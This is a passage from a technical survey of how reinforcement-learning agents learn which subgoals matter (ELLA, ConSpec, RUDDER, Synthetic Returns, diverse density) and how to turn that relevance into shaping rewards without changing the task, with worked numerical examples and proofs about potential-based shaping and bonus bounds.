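Mirchandani and colleagues suggested three improvements to how ELLA learns relevance. ELLA could keep a belief distribution over decompositions instead of a single list, take the order of subgoals into account, and start from prior knowledge about language. Other researchers have since tried all three ideas, but in new systems rather than in ELLA.

A belief distribution assigns a probability to each possibility, so one contrary observation lowers a probability without setting it to zero. A simple version for single subgoals needs only counts. If the detector marked the green key in 19 of 20 successes, intersection deletes the key because it is missing from one. If all frequencies are considered equally likely at first, the Bayesian estimate of the key's frequency is (19 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 91%. A subgoal that appeared in eight of the 20 successes gets 41%. This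 keeps an occasional missed detection from eliminating a subgoal, but it does not help rule out a ball that the agent happens to pass in 19 of the 20 successes.

Probabilistic estimates of task structure predate ELLA. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020) describes an agent that plays a few episodes of a new task and then infers a graph of what each subtask requires and how much reward it brings. The method picks the single graph under which the observed episodes are most probable, but it doesn't measure how uncertain that graph is.

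*SCAD* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, comes closer to what Mirchandani and colleagues had in mind. The agent attempts the same task several times and describes each subtask in words. The method groups descriptions with similar meanings and arranges the attempts in a tree, so that it compares choices made after the same history. It evaluates each choice by how the attempts ended. It relies heavily on a prior estimate at points in the tree that few attempts have reached, and less so as more attempts reach them. Because the method makes several attempts at each task, it also avoids the shortage of successes that ELLA faced on Sequence-Maze, where most instructions had none.

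Other systems use graded values instead of a yes-or-no decision. *GraphHCA* (2026) pools many attempts into one graph of states and estimates the probability of success from each state. It credits each step with the change in the logarithm of that probability. A step from a 20% chance of success to a 40% chance gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, and so does a step from 5% to 10%. *MileGPO* (2026) keeps distinct milestones but weights each one by how reliable the evidence for it is.

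### Learning the order

ELLA's lists have no order. Carta and colleagues point out that neither ELLA nor EAGER retains the "before" and "after" of a Sequence-Maze instruction. If the instruction is to move the yellow ball and then open the grey door, an agent that opens the door first and then moves the ball collects the same bonuses as one that follows the instruction.

*Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) describes a task whose subgoals have a required order and include alternatives. A robot must fetch a diamond from across a river within a time limit. It has to recharge, then pick up either a board or a wheel to get across, and then reach the diamond. The robot does not know about the river and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Intersecting the successful attempts would leave out the means of crossing the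 river. One success contains the charger, the board and the diamond, and another contains the charger, the wheel and the diamond, so only the charger and the diamond are common to both.

Xu and Fekri's method stores the possible routes as a tree. It finds one subgoal at a time by comparing the states the agent reaches in successful and failed episodes, counting only the first visit to each state and favouring states that come soon after the last subgoal it found. Each new subgoal adds a branch, and the agent then explores from there. The search ends when the tree accounts for every success, which in the robot's case takes two branches, one through the board and one through the wheel. In nine tasks across three simulated worlds, the method found subgoals better than earlier methods and solved the tasks more efficiently. But each tree describes only one task, so learning a separate tree for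 every Sequence-Maze instruction would run into the same shortage of successes as learning a separate list for each.

*APEX* (2026) combines order with averages. It keeps a graph of milestones in which an arrow leads from each milestone to those it makes possible. A language model reads a summary of each episode and assigns a reward r(v) to every milestone v that the agent attempted. The credit for a milestone is

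G_v = r(v) + γ · (sum of G_u over the attempted milestones u that v directly makes possible)

If getting a key earns nothing by itself and unlocking the treasure room earns 10, the key gets a credit of 9 when γ is 0.9. The system averages each milestone's credit over the episodes in which the agent attempted it. An episode without an attempt leaves the average unchanged, whereas in ELLA a single success without a subgoal can delete that subgoal. The weak point is how the language model divides the reward, because a mistake there affects the credit of every earlier milestone on the path.

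### Starting from what a language model knows

ELLA starts with no information about which subgoals matter, although anyone who reads "open the green door" might guess that a green key would be useful. A language model can also predict this before the agent first succeeds.

In an early attempt to learn from an agent's experience, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024, *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*) gave a language model written descriptions of an agent exploring Minigrid or Crafter and asked it for general knowledge about the world. The model answered by writing code, choosing the better of two episodes, or suggesting goals, and the system turned these answers into added reward. All three versions sped up learning. But the model never saw the task, so its advice covered what is useful in general, such as avoiding walls, rather than which subgoals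 matter for a particular instruction.

In *STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the language model does receive the task. It writes an ordered list of subgoals and assigns each state to a stage on that list, and the agent earns added reward for moving to a later stage. The agents still did well when parts of the order were wrong. However, Gu and colleagues assume that every successful episode passes through all the subgoals in order, which rules out a choice like the one between the board and the wheel. Their agent also learns from a fixed dataset, so it never uses its own successes to correct the list.

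The MIRA system of Nourzad and Joe-Wong makes such corrections. It stores each suggestion from the language model with a confidence score. The suggestion's influence on training is proportional to that score, to its expected reward and to how closely the agent's behaviour matches it. When the agent finds a better way to reach a subgoal, its own episode replaces the suggestion. The system removes entries that have gone unused for a set number of episodes, and it queries the language model for new ones only when the stored entries have given almost no guidance for several episodes in a row. The language model's influence shrinks during training, so a wrong suggestion can slow the agent down early without determining what it finally learns. However, lack of use is only a rough sign of irrelevance, because an agent that keeps repeating a useless step would keep the entry for that step in use.

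*PriorZero* (2026) provides evidence from BabyAI itself that knowledge of language helps with complex instructions. Its agent plans by simulating the results of its actions, and a language model suggests where to begin the search. On the SynthLoc level, whose instructions identify objects by their position ("next to", "to the left of"), the agent had an average return of 0.96, compared with 0.0 for a similar planner without the language model. The language model was not enough by itself on levels that require subgoals in a certain order, where planning made the decisive difference. Because the language model suggests actions rather than which subgoals are relevant, the experiment supports Mirchandani and colleagues' idea only indirectly.

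In the newest systems, the language model writes the whole decomposition. In *SGR-OPSD* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 writes an ordered plan from the instruction alone, without seeing earlier attempts. The system then measures how much seeing the plan changes the probability that the agent's own model assigns to each action the agent took. It gives more credit to successful actions that the plan supports, and less blame to supported actions in failed attempts. It then adjusts these weights using a graph of the agent's progress through the subgoals.

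ELLA's intersection rule would soon discard subgoals from even a good written decomposition. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write subgoals for tasks on websites and compares the subgoals an agent reached with whether it finished the task. Some successful agents took another route and skipped one or more subgoals, and intersection would remove those subgoals after a single such success. Yet the subgoals were good at separating promising attempts from failures, which can only be seen by recording failures as well as successes.

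## Comparing successes with failures

ELLA does not use failed episodes, although nearly all episodes fail early in training. Other methods compare failed episodes with successful ones to identify which subgoals matter.

### A room and a key

Suppose an agent has to open a locked door. It plays 100 episodes, of which 20 succeed and 80 fail. One candidate subgoal is being in the starting room, which is the same in every episode. Another is picking up the key, which the agent does in all 20 successes and in 24 of the 80 failures.

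| Subgoal | Successes that contain it | Failures that contain it | Success rate with it | Difference from the overall rate of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the start room | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Pick up the key | 20 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 20/44 = 0.45 | 0.25 |

Both subgoals occur in every success, so ELLA's intersection rule would keep both. The failures show that only the key makes success more likely than usual.

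The last column compares each subgoal with the overall success rate because the success gap, P(S | G) − P(S | not G), requires some episodes without the subgoal, and every episode contains the start room. Where both measures exist, they are related by

P(S | G) − P(S) = P(not G) · [P(S | G) − P(S | not G)]

For the key, this is 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.25. As the agent learns to fetch the key, P(not G) shrinks and the difference falls towards zero. A system that keeps re-estimating relevance from recent episodes may therefore stop treating the key as relevant once the agent has learned to fetch it. Like the success gap, this measure cannot rule out a subgoal that accompanies success without contributing to it.

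### Diverse density

The idea of using both successful and unsuccessful episodes to find subgoals goes back at least to McGovern and Barto's *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density* (2001). They looked for bottlenecks, meaning states that the agent visits on successful paths but not on unsuccessful ones. Diverse density is a score for problems where labels apply to groups of examples rather than single examples. Here each group is an episode, and its examples are the agent's observations.

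For a candidate state, let p_j be a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how closely the observation at step j matches it. The probability that no observation in an episode matches is the product of all the (1 − p_j). Call this product M. The diverse density of the state is then

DD = (product of 1 − M over all successes) × (product of M over all failures)

The score is high if every success contains a match and no failure does. If p_j is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, a single failure that contains the key reduces the key's score to zero, the same as the room's. With softer matching, where a match counts as 0.5 and each episode contains at most one match, the key scores 0.5⁴⁴ and the room 0.5¹⁰⁰, so the key ranks far higher. McGovern and Barto used a bell curve for p_j, so that near matches count too.

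*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of how agents can learn reusable skills, gives a simpler version that replaces the probability of a match with the share of an episode's steps spent in the state. A single visit during a 50-step failure multiplies the score by 0.98, whereas a success without the state multiplies it by zero. With this change, failures hardly affect the score, so it behaves much like ELLA's intersection rule.

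In a companion paper, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals* (2001), McGovern and Barto tested their method on a 21-by-10 grid of two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent started in the left room and had to reach a corner of the right one. After each episode, it calculated which states had the highest diverse density. Once a state had ranked highest often enough, the agent learned a separate skill for reaching it. In 30 runs, most of the states it chose were near the doorway, and it learned the task considerably faster than an agent without such skills.

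However, McGovern and Barto used no failures or other negative examples in this experiment. They counted every episode that reached the goal as a success. They also hand-wrote a filter to exclude states near the start and the goal, in effect removing the start room, because those states appear in every success and would otherwise have scored highly.

In another test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ball and put it down near a wall. It discovered the subgoal of being close to the ball and facing it. The search covered only two measurements, the width and position of the ball in the robot's view, so the designers had already decided much of what could be relevant.

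McGovern and Barto recognised that useful subgoals also occur in failed episodes, and suggested giving each negative example less weight or grading episodes by how successful they were. Their method was also limited because the agent had to reach the goal by itself before it could discover any subgoals.

### ConSpec's prototypes

A step such as picking up a flat object can look different every time, unlike a doorway, which is a single tile. *Contrastive Retrospection* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains a network to recognise such steps. The method, ConSpec, learns which steps are critical while it learns to recognise them, so it needs neither a set of candidate steps nor a separately trained detector for when a step is complete.

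The network turns each observation into a vector. ConSpec also learns a small set of vectors called prototypes, each of which comes to represent one critical step. ConSpec measures how well an observation matches a prototype by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The network can map many different images to the same direction, so a single prototype can match all of them. Most of the experiments used eight prototypes.

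ConSpec keeps 16 successful and 16 failed episodes in separate memories, replacing the oldest as new ones arrive. A shared memory would contain hardly any successes early in training. For each prototype i and episode k, ConSpec finds the highest similarity at any step, m_ik. It then adjusts the network and the prototypes to reduce the loss

L = Σ_i [average of |1 − m_ik| over successes + average of |m_ik| over failures] + α · D

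The success term is small if the prototype matches something in every success, and the failure term is small if it matches nothing in the failures. D is a diversity penalty, which is high when different prototypes match the same moments. Without it, all eight prototypes could end up matching the same key.

Consider ideal prototypes for the room and the key, with a similarity of 1 when the agent reaches the subgoal and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the diversity penalty, their losses are:

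| What the prototype matches | Success term | Failure term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start room | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Picking up the key | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A prototype for the room is no better than one that never matches anything. For ideal prototypes, the total is 1 − [P(G | S) − P(G | F)], where F means failure. ConSpec therefore searches for whatever differs most in frequency between successes and failures.

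By this measure, the door opening would be the best match because it happens in every success and in no failure. The diversity penalty pushes the other prototypes towards different moments, such as picking up the key.

Once ConSpec has found the key, it gives the agent a bonus for picking it up. The agent then picks up the key in more episodes, including ones that fail for other reasons. If the agent picked up the key in 95% of failures, the loss for the key would rise from 0.3 to 0.95, and further training could move the prototype away from the key.

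Sun and colleagues prevent this by freezing the set of episodes that defines a prototype once the prototype separates successes from failures well enough. For 25 training steps in a row, the prototype's average score in successes must be above 0.6 and exceed its average score in failures by more than 0.6. The ideal key prototype qualifies with a difference of 0.7, but it would not if the agent also picked up the key in half of the failures. ConSpec learned the tasks with several keys even without freezing, so freezing is a precaution.

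### From flat objects to Montezuma's Revenge

Sun and colleagues built a three-dimensional task called OrangeTree to test whether ConSpec could recognise a step that has no fixed appearance. The agent first enters a room with two objects, one flat (such as a box or table) and one round or spiky, and can pick up one of them. It then spends 40 steps in a waiting room before reaching an orange tree. It can pick an orange only by standing on a flat object.

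ConSpec, added to the standard PPO algorithm, came close to the maximum reward, while PPO alone and two other methods did poorly. One prototype matched picking up a flat object of any type or colour. The agent also succeeded with black objects, which it had not seen in training. When the colours of the room changed, the prototypes still worked, but the policy needed up to 20 more training steps.

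Newer evidence suggests that subgoals should cover classes of states. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) trained two agents on the same fixed subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent that had to match the exact image of each subgoal scored 0, while the one that learned which features of the image mattered scored about 1,100. The subgoals came from a search for novel states, so the experiment does not test comparing successes with failures.

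In the multi-key-to-door tasks, ConSpec had to find several critical steps. The agent collects between one and four keys, with 85 steps of waiting after each, and gets a reward only for leaving through the last door. The four-key version takes 405 steps. Different prototypes came to match different keys, and three were enough to learn the four-key task.

After Sun and colleagues subtracted exploration time, ConSpec's training time stayed roughly constant as the number of keys rose. The subtraction is important because ConSpec can't compare successes with failures until it has a first success, and the wait for that success grows with the number of keys. Three other methods for assigning credit over long delays (RUDDER, Synthetic Returns and Temporal Value Transport) learned the task with one key, but their performance collapsed as the number of keys increased.

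The Montezuma's Revenge result is the clearest sign of how much failures can contribute. PPO alone usually scores nothing in this game, but with ConSpec it learned from as few as two successful episodes to get at least the first reward. The main experiment used ten runs and left out four more that stopped early because of a software problem.

Sun and colleagues suggest that ConSpec benefits mostly from the large supply of failures. This is plausible. Suppose an irrelevant event occurs in 40% of all episodes. It has a 16% chance of appearing in both successes, and intersection would then keep it. But it would also appear in about six of the 16 stored failures, which gives it a loss of about 0.4. A critical step that the agent hardly ever completes without succeeding would have a loss near zero.

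Failures are less useful for ruling out rare coincidences. An irrelevant event that occurs in 5% of episodes has only a 1 in 400 chance of appearing in both successes, but a complex game contains many such events. Any that do appear in both will have a loss of only about 0.05.

### Predicting success forwards

RUDDER and Synthetic Returns instead learn to predict reward from what has happened so far, and use the prediction to credit earlier steps.

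*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a recurrent network to predict an episode's final return at every step. The change in the prediction from one step to the next becomes the reward for that step. In the room-and-key example, with a reward of 1 for success, an accurate prediction starts at 0.20 and does not change while the agent is in the room. It rises to 0.45 when the agent picks up the key and to 1 when the door opens. Picking up the key therefore earns 0.25, the same as the difference in the first table. RUDDER corrects any remaining error at the end of the episode, so the rewards still add up to the original return.

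Later observations can hide the importance of earlier actions. If the screen shows that the agent is carrying the key, the network can predict success from the last few images without using the pickup itself. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and counter it by feeding the network the differences between consecutive observations. Prediction errors also cause problems because any unjustified change in the prediction becomes a false reward. A recurrent network reduces these errors by carrying information forward instead of evaluating each state separately.

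In 2018, Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER with PPO on 52 Atari games. RUDDER learned faster on 32 of them and had a higher final score on 29. The gains were largest in games with long delays before the reward, such as Bowling. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several variants by other researchers, including one that spreads the return evenly over all steps and another that fits the return using random subsets of steps.

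Synthetic Returns, which Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, introduced, predicts each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier states:

r_t ≈ g(s_t) · Σ_(k<t) c(s_k) + b(s_t)

Here b is the part that the current state explains, c is the contribution of each earlier state, and g, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much those contributions count at the current step. The agent receives c(s) as a bonus when it reaches state s, without waiting for the reward that c predicts.

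In one test, the agent could pick up a key, then collected apples for 60 steps, and finally could open a door if it had the key. The apples gave rewards, which made it harder to see that the key mattered. A standard agent learned to collect the apples but did not consistently fetch the key. With Synthetic Returns, c rose sharply when the agent picked up the key, and the agent learned to open the door. The method also reached human performance on the Atari game Skiing with 25 times fewer steps than the best earlier agent, although results varied considerably between runs.

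### Is it easier to look back?

Sun and colleagues argue that identifying critical steps by looking back from success is easier than predicting success from the steps. If a task requires four keys, each key appears in every success, so a system can look for each one separately. But to predict success, it has to learn how the four keys work together.

For a single subgoal, the two directions contain the same information. By Bayes' rule,

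P(S | G) / P(F | G) = [P(S) / P(F)] · [P(G | S) / P(G | F)]

For the key, this is 20/24 = (20/80) × (1/0.3). The left side is the success rate among attempts that include the key. The last factor is how often the key appears in successes divided by how often it appears in all attempts. Either can be calculated from the other if the overall success rate, 20/80, is known.

The difference appears when several steps are necessary. Suppose the agent needs every one of k keys and picks up each with a probability of one half, independently of the others. If each method learned perfectly, the signals would be:

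| Keys needed | Success rate | ConSpec: frequency in successes minus failures | RUDDER: reward for the first key | Synthetic Returns: credit for each key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

ConSpec's signal never falls below one half, while the other two methods' signals halve with each additional key. Small prediction errors could easily drown out a reward of 0.004. This may help explain why RUDDER and Synthetic Returns collapsed in the multi-key tasks, although the real tasks differ from this simple model. Sun and colleagues tried to give Synthetic Returns a fair test. The original version failed to learn their tasks in the available time, so they used a modified version that performed better.

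This weakness comes partly from how these methods turn predictions into credit. In the example, each key the agent picks up doubles its chance of success. A system that bases credit on the logarithm of that chance, as GraphHCA does, would therefore give every key the same credit, no matter how many keys the task requires. But it would still have to learn to estimate very small probabilities.

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) also uses logarithms. It trains a classifier to tell whether a state and action come from a successful or a failed episode. The classifier's output is used to calculate how much more common that state and action are in successes than in failures. The logarithm of this ratio, kept within fixed limits, is added to the task's reward. If we ignore when each event occurs, the room would get log(1/1)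 = 0 and the key log(1/0.3) = 1.2. When an existing robot model was trained further, this method roughly doubled the speed of learning compared with rewarding only success. It also worked on real robots, including on some tasks that the agent did not learn from the success reward alone.

ConSpec outperforms particular forward-predicting methods when every success requires the same steps, but this does not show that looking back is generally easier than predicting ahead.

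### Alternative routes and interacting steps

Comparing successes with failures is less reliable when there are several ways to succeed. Xu and Fekri's robot, for example, can cross the river with either a board or a wheel. Suppose it uses each in half of its successes and picks up each in 10% of its failures. A prototype for the board then has a loss of 0.6, because it misses half of the successes (0.5) and matches 10% of the failures (0.1). A prototype for standing on the riverbank has a lower loss of 0.5, because the robot stands there in every success and half of its failures.

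ConSpec could avoid this by learning one prototype for both objects, much as it learned one for boxes and tables. That prototype would have a loss of at most 0.2. Avoiding the problem is harder when each route has several steps. If one prototype covers the first step of either route and another covers the second, the agent can collect both bonuses by taking the first step of one route and the second step of the other, without getting closer to success.

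*Automatic Critical Mechanic Discovery Using Playtraces in Video Games* (Green, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) uses only the winning playthrough with the fewest different kinds of event. This avoids mixing routes and removes much of the irrelevant activity. The method then identifies which events in that playthrough are needed to win. Adding bonuses for these events improved a game-playing program in all four games tested. However, the method assumes that each level has a single path to victory, so it could treat one of several routes as the only one.

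Evaluating each step separately can also miss steps that matter only in combination. Suppose a gate opens when two levers are both up or both down, and the agent sets each at random. "First lever up" occurs in half the successes and half the failures, so its loss is 1, the same as the start room's. ConSpec could find the pattern if a single observation showed both levers, but not if it had to evaluate them separately. A forward predictor that remembers the first lever can learn to predict the outcome once the agent sets the second.

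### What counts as a failure

Many tasks have a score instead of a clear success or failure. For Atari games, Sun and colleagues treated the highest-scoring episodes in each batch as successes and drew failures at random from the rest. ConSpec improved performance on versions of Pong, Bowling and AirRaid in which the agent receives its score only at the end. It also helped on three simulated movement tasks, where success was again defined relatively. But the standard changes as the agent improves, so the same behavior might count as a success early in training and a failure later.

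A clear success or failure label can also hide useful behaviour. An agent may fetch the key, cross the room and run out of time one tile from the door. ConSpec treats that episode as evidence against fetching the key as a subgoal. *TW-CRL* (2025), which learns rewards from successful and failed demonstrations, treats every failure as gradual movement towards a "trap state". This is the state in which the episode ended, so for this agent it would be standing in front of the door with the key.

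*R³L* (2026) makes a closer comparison when training language-model agents. It pairs a successful attempt with a failed one that began identically, and trains only on the steps after they diverge, so a late mistake does not count against the good steps before it. But if both attempts had fetched the key before diverging, fetching it would get no credit here either.

*TrajEvolve* (2026) learns to locate the mistake within a failed attempt. It first removes individual steps from successful attempts and replays the rest to see whether the task still succeeds. In one household task, four searches of drawers proved unnecessary, while all six steps for finding, picking up, cleaning and delivering an object were needed. The resulting labels help train a model to find the first wrong step in failed attempts, where removing steps and checking for success would not work.

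All these comparisons require at least one success. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) examines groups of eight attempts that all fail, so their outcomes provide almost no information about which steps were useful. It uses a model that estimates the probability that each step made progress. In the first round of training, steps that reached somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up a fifth of all steps in these groups, but nearly all of the tenth that received the most credit. Exploring and handling objects are useful in many household tasks, so a step can receive high credit without being relevant to the particular task. The credit still gives the agent something to learn from before its first success.

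## Turning relevance into reward without changing the task

Once a system has estimated which subgoals are relevant, it has to reward the agent for reaching them without teaching it to do something other than the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with an agent that learned to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent therefore rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

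*Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives a smaller version of the problem. Each step costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, it can earn more by repeating this than by going to the goal.

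### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, suppose the states on the way to the goal have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so going back and forth loses 2 points in total.

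The proof that this leaves the best policies unchanged is short. Over an episode that passes through states s_0, s_1, …, s_N, the extra reward adds up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The agent's actions don't affect Φ(s_0), the potential of the starting state. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping therefore changes the return of every episode from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same. Klassen points out that potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

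To keep shaping from changing the task, the potential has to be zero wherever an episode stops, including whatever state the agent is in when time runs out. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, entering the first from a state with zero potential earns 109.9 in total and entering the second earns 990, so the agent learns to prefer the second, which has no reward. Cancelling the shaping reward on the last step would not be enough, because the states just before the end could have potentials that differ just as much.

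Potentials can also reward subgoals. Klassen describes a grid from Ng and colleagues' experiments in which the agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The state records which flags it already has. If n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal, the potential is

Φ(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5

Each flag raises the potential by t/5, so the agent's reward for reaching one is about a fifth of the estimated total penalty for the journey. Goyal and colleagues' LEARN also uses a potential.

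Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward without this form can lead to worse policies in some task unless the designer knows more about the task. ELLA's bonuses do not quite have this form, so their safety depends on extra assumptions about the task.

### ELLA's bonus and its subtraction

ELLA adds a bonus λ the first time the agent completes each relevant subgoal in an episode. Limiting each subgoal to one bonus prevents the agent from repeating a subgoal to collect more reward. If the agent completes several subgoals on the same step, it still gets only one λ.

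If the episode succeeds, ELLA takes the bonuses back on the last step. For an episode of N steps with bonuses at steps t, it subtracts

sum of λ · γ^(t−N)

Suppose λ is 0.25, the agent earns one bonus at step 10, and it completes the task at step 30. With γ = 0.99, ELLA subtracts 0.25 × 0.99⁻²⁰ = 0.31 from the reward at step 30. This is more than the original bonus because later rewards are discounted more. The subtraction, which Mirchandani and colleagues call neutralisation, gives a successful episode the same return it would have had without bonuses, so a successful agent gains nothing from visiting extra objects. Those visits even lower its return slightly, because BabyAI gives smaller rewards for slower successes.

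If the episode fails, the agent keeps its bonuses. Subtracting them would leave every failed episode with a return of zero, which is the problem the bonuses are meant to solve.

This scheme is closely related to potential-based shaping. The potential can be defined as a running total of the bonuses so far that grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step. This total depends on the agent's history, so the history has to count as part of the state, as it does in Mirchandani and colleagues' proof. The formula for F then gives exactly λ when the agent completes a relevant subgoal and zero on other steps. Setting the potential to zero at a success makes F subtract the whole total, which is the amount ELLA subtracts. ELLA subtracts nothing after a failure, so in Grześ's terms, failed episodes end in states whose potential is not zero.

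Mirchandani and colleagues considered neutralising failures as well. They acknowledge that this would protect the best policies, but argue that it could lose much of the gain in learning speed. This is plausible for an algorithm that learns mainly from whole returns. But a potential can help even when it cancels by the end of the episode, because it acts much like giving the agent better initial estimates of each state's value.

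Some evidence from a similar task suggests that a bonus can still be useful when it cancels out fully. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted curiosity bonuses into a potential-based form. They tested this on Cliff Walking and on DoorKey, a Minigrid task in which the agent needs a key to get through a door. The conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training. However, the experiment did not use ELLA's subgoals.

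### How large the bonus can be

Because the agent keeps its bonuses after a failure, they must be small enough that failing never pays better than succeeding. Let |G| be the number of subgoals in the candidate set, H the time limit and r_H the reward for a success on the very last step. A failed episode can earn at most one bonus per candidate, so its return is at most λ·|G|. The slowest possible success is worth γ^H·r_H. Failure is always worse if

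λ < γ^H · r_H / |G|

PutNext-Room has 36 candidates and a limit of 128 steps. ELLA multiplies BabyAI's rewards by 20, so a success on the last step earns 20 × 0.1 = 2. The bound is therefore 0.276 × 2 / 36, or about 0.015, which is tiny compared with the 15.8 the agent would earn for succeeding at step 30.

Mirchandani and colleagues therefore relax the bound by assuming that a good policy finishes sooner. If it needs at most M steps, M can replace H in the discount and the reward.

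| Assumed longest solution, in steps | Reward on that step | Discount factor γ^M | Upper bound on λ | Value used in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no assumption) | 2.00 | 0.276 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 5.94 | 0.366 | 0.060 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 14.38 | 0.669 | 0.267 | 0.25 |

In their tests on PutNext-Room, the smallest bonus had little effect on how fast the agent learned, while middle values sped up learning. The largest values, which they deliberately set high enough to violate policy invariance badly, distracted the agent from the task and made learning unstable. The published curves show the variation between runs only for the agent without bonuses, so it is hard to tell how much the results for neighbouring values of λ really differ.

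The main experiments used 0.25 on the PutNext, Unlock and Combo levels and 0.5 on Open-and-Pick and Sequence, which have longer time limits. Both values exceed the bound that can be set without knowledge of the task, so ELLA still depends on its designers' guess about how long a good solution takes.

The relaxed bound also protects less than the original. With λ = 0.25 and all 36 subgoals still marked relevant, a failed episode could in principle earn close to 9. A success within 40 steps earns at least 9.6, but one at step 100 earns only 2.2. An agent that could succeed only slowly might then do better by collecting bonuses until time ran out. In practice it would earn less than 9, since reaching that total would require finding every kind of object in time. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest tightening the bound by estimating how many subgoals are available in an episode.

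Learning relevance by itself solves most of this problem. Once the classifier outputs yes for only the two objects named in a "put next" instruction, a failed episode can earn at most 0.5. Even a success on the last step is worth 0.55, so a bonus of 0.25 satisfies the strict requirement without any assumption about solution length. The risk of distraction is greatest at the start of training, when the system has learned the least about which bonuses to give. This is also when the agent most needs them.

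### When success is uncertain

The bound ensures that any successful episode within the assumed length is worth more than any failed one. The best policy may still change, because a policy can succeed in some episodes and fail in others.

In their proof, Mirchandani and colleagues consider a state from which the agent can solve the task in k more steps. They assign the best policy a value of γ^k·R in that state, where R is the reward for success, but this is correct only if the policy always succeeds. They then compare solving the task with collecting bonuses alone, and leave out policies that do each some of the time.

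In a counterexample with invented figures, an agent has to search two rooms within a time limit and earns 10 for success, with no discounting. With 36 candidate subgoals, the bound is 10/36 = 0.278, so a bonus with λ = 0.25 is small enough. Policy A goes straight to the search and earns no bonuses. Policy B first visits two nearby objects that the classifier counts as relevant, and the detour makes it run out of time slightly more often.

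| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 48% |
| True value | 0.50 × 10 = 5.00 | 0.48 × 10 = 4.80 |
| Average bonus kept after failures | 0 | 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26 |
| Value with bonuses | 5.00 | 5.06 |

The agent would learn policy B, although policy A is better at the task. The example does not contradict the proof, which assumes that the best policy is certain to succeed, because neither policy here is. But that assumption is doubtful in BabyAI, where the agent sees only the tiles in front of it. Even the best policy may look in the wrong room first and run out of time. Mirchandani and colleagues call the extension from full to partial views straightforward, which is true of the algorithm, but this step of the proof does not carry over.

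Shaping can do only limited damage. A policy's value with bonuses equals its true value plus the average bonus it keeps after failures, so the agent can prefer a worse policy only if that policy's extra bonus makes up for its lower true value. In the example, the detour could lower B's true value by up to 2.6% of the possible reward and the agent would still prefer B. If B succeeded 99% of the time, it would keep an average bonus of only 0.005, and the largest loss would be 0.05 percentage points of success. The bonuses lose their influence as the agent becomes reliable, but they can keep distorting its behaviour in a task where even the best policy often fails.

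Neutralising the failed episodes as well would restore the correct order, with 5.00 for A and 4.80 for B.

The proof also excludes states from which the agent can no longer finish in time. For example, an agent with ten steps left and a door twenty steps away will still collect whatever bonuses it can reach. This doesn't reduce the task reward for that episode, which would be zero anyway.

### When the relevance estimate changes

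A bonus that ELLA gives early in training may disappear later, when the classifier stops treating the subgoal as relevant. The telescoping proof assumed a fixed potential, but Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. The extension requires the system to subtract the same number when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived, even if the state's potential has changed in the meantime (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*).

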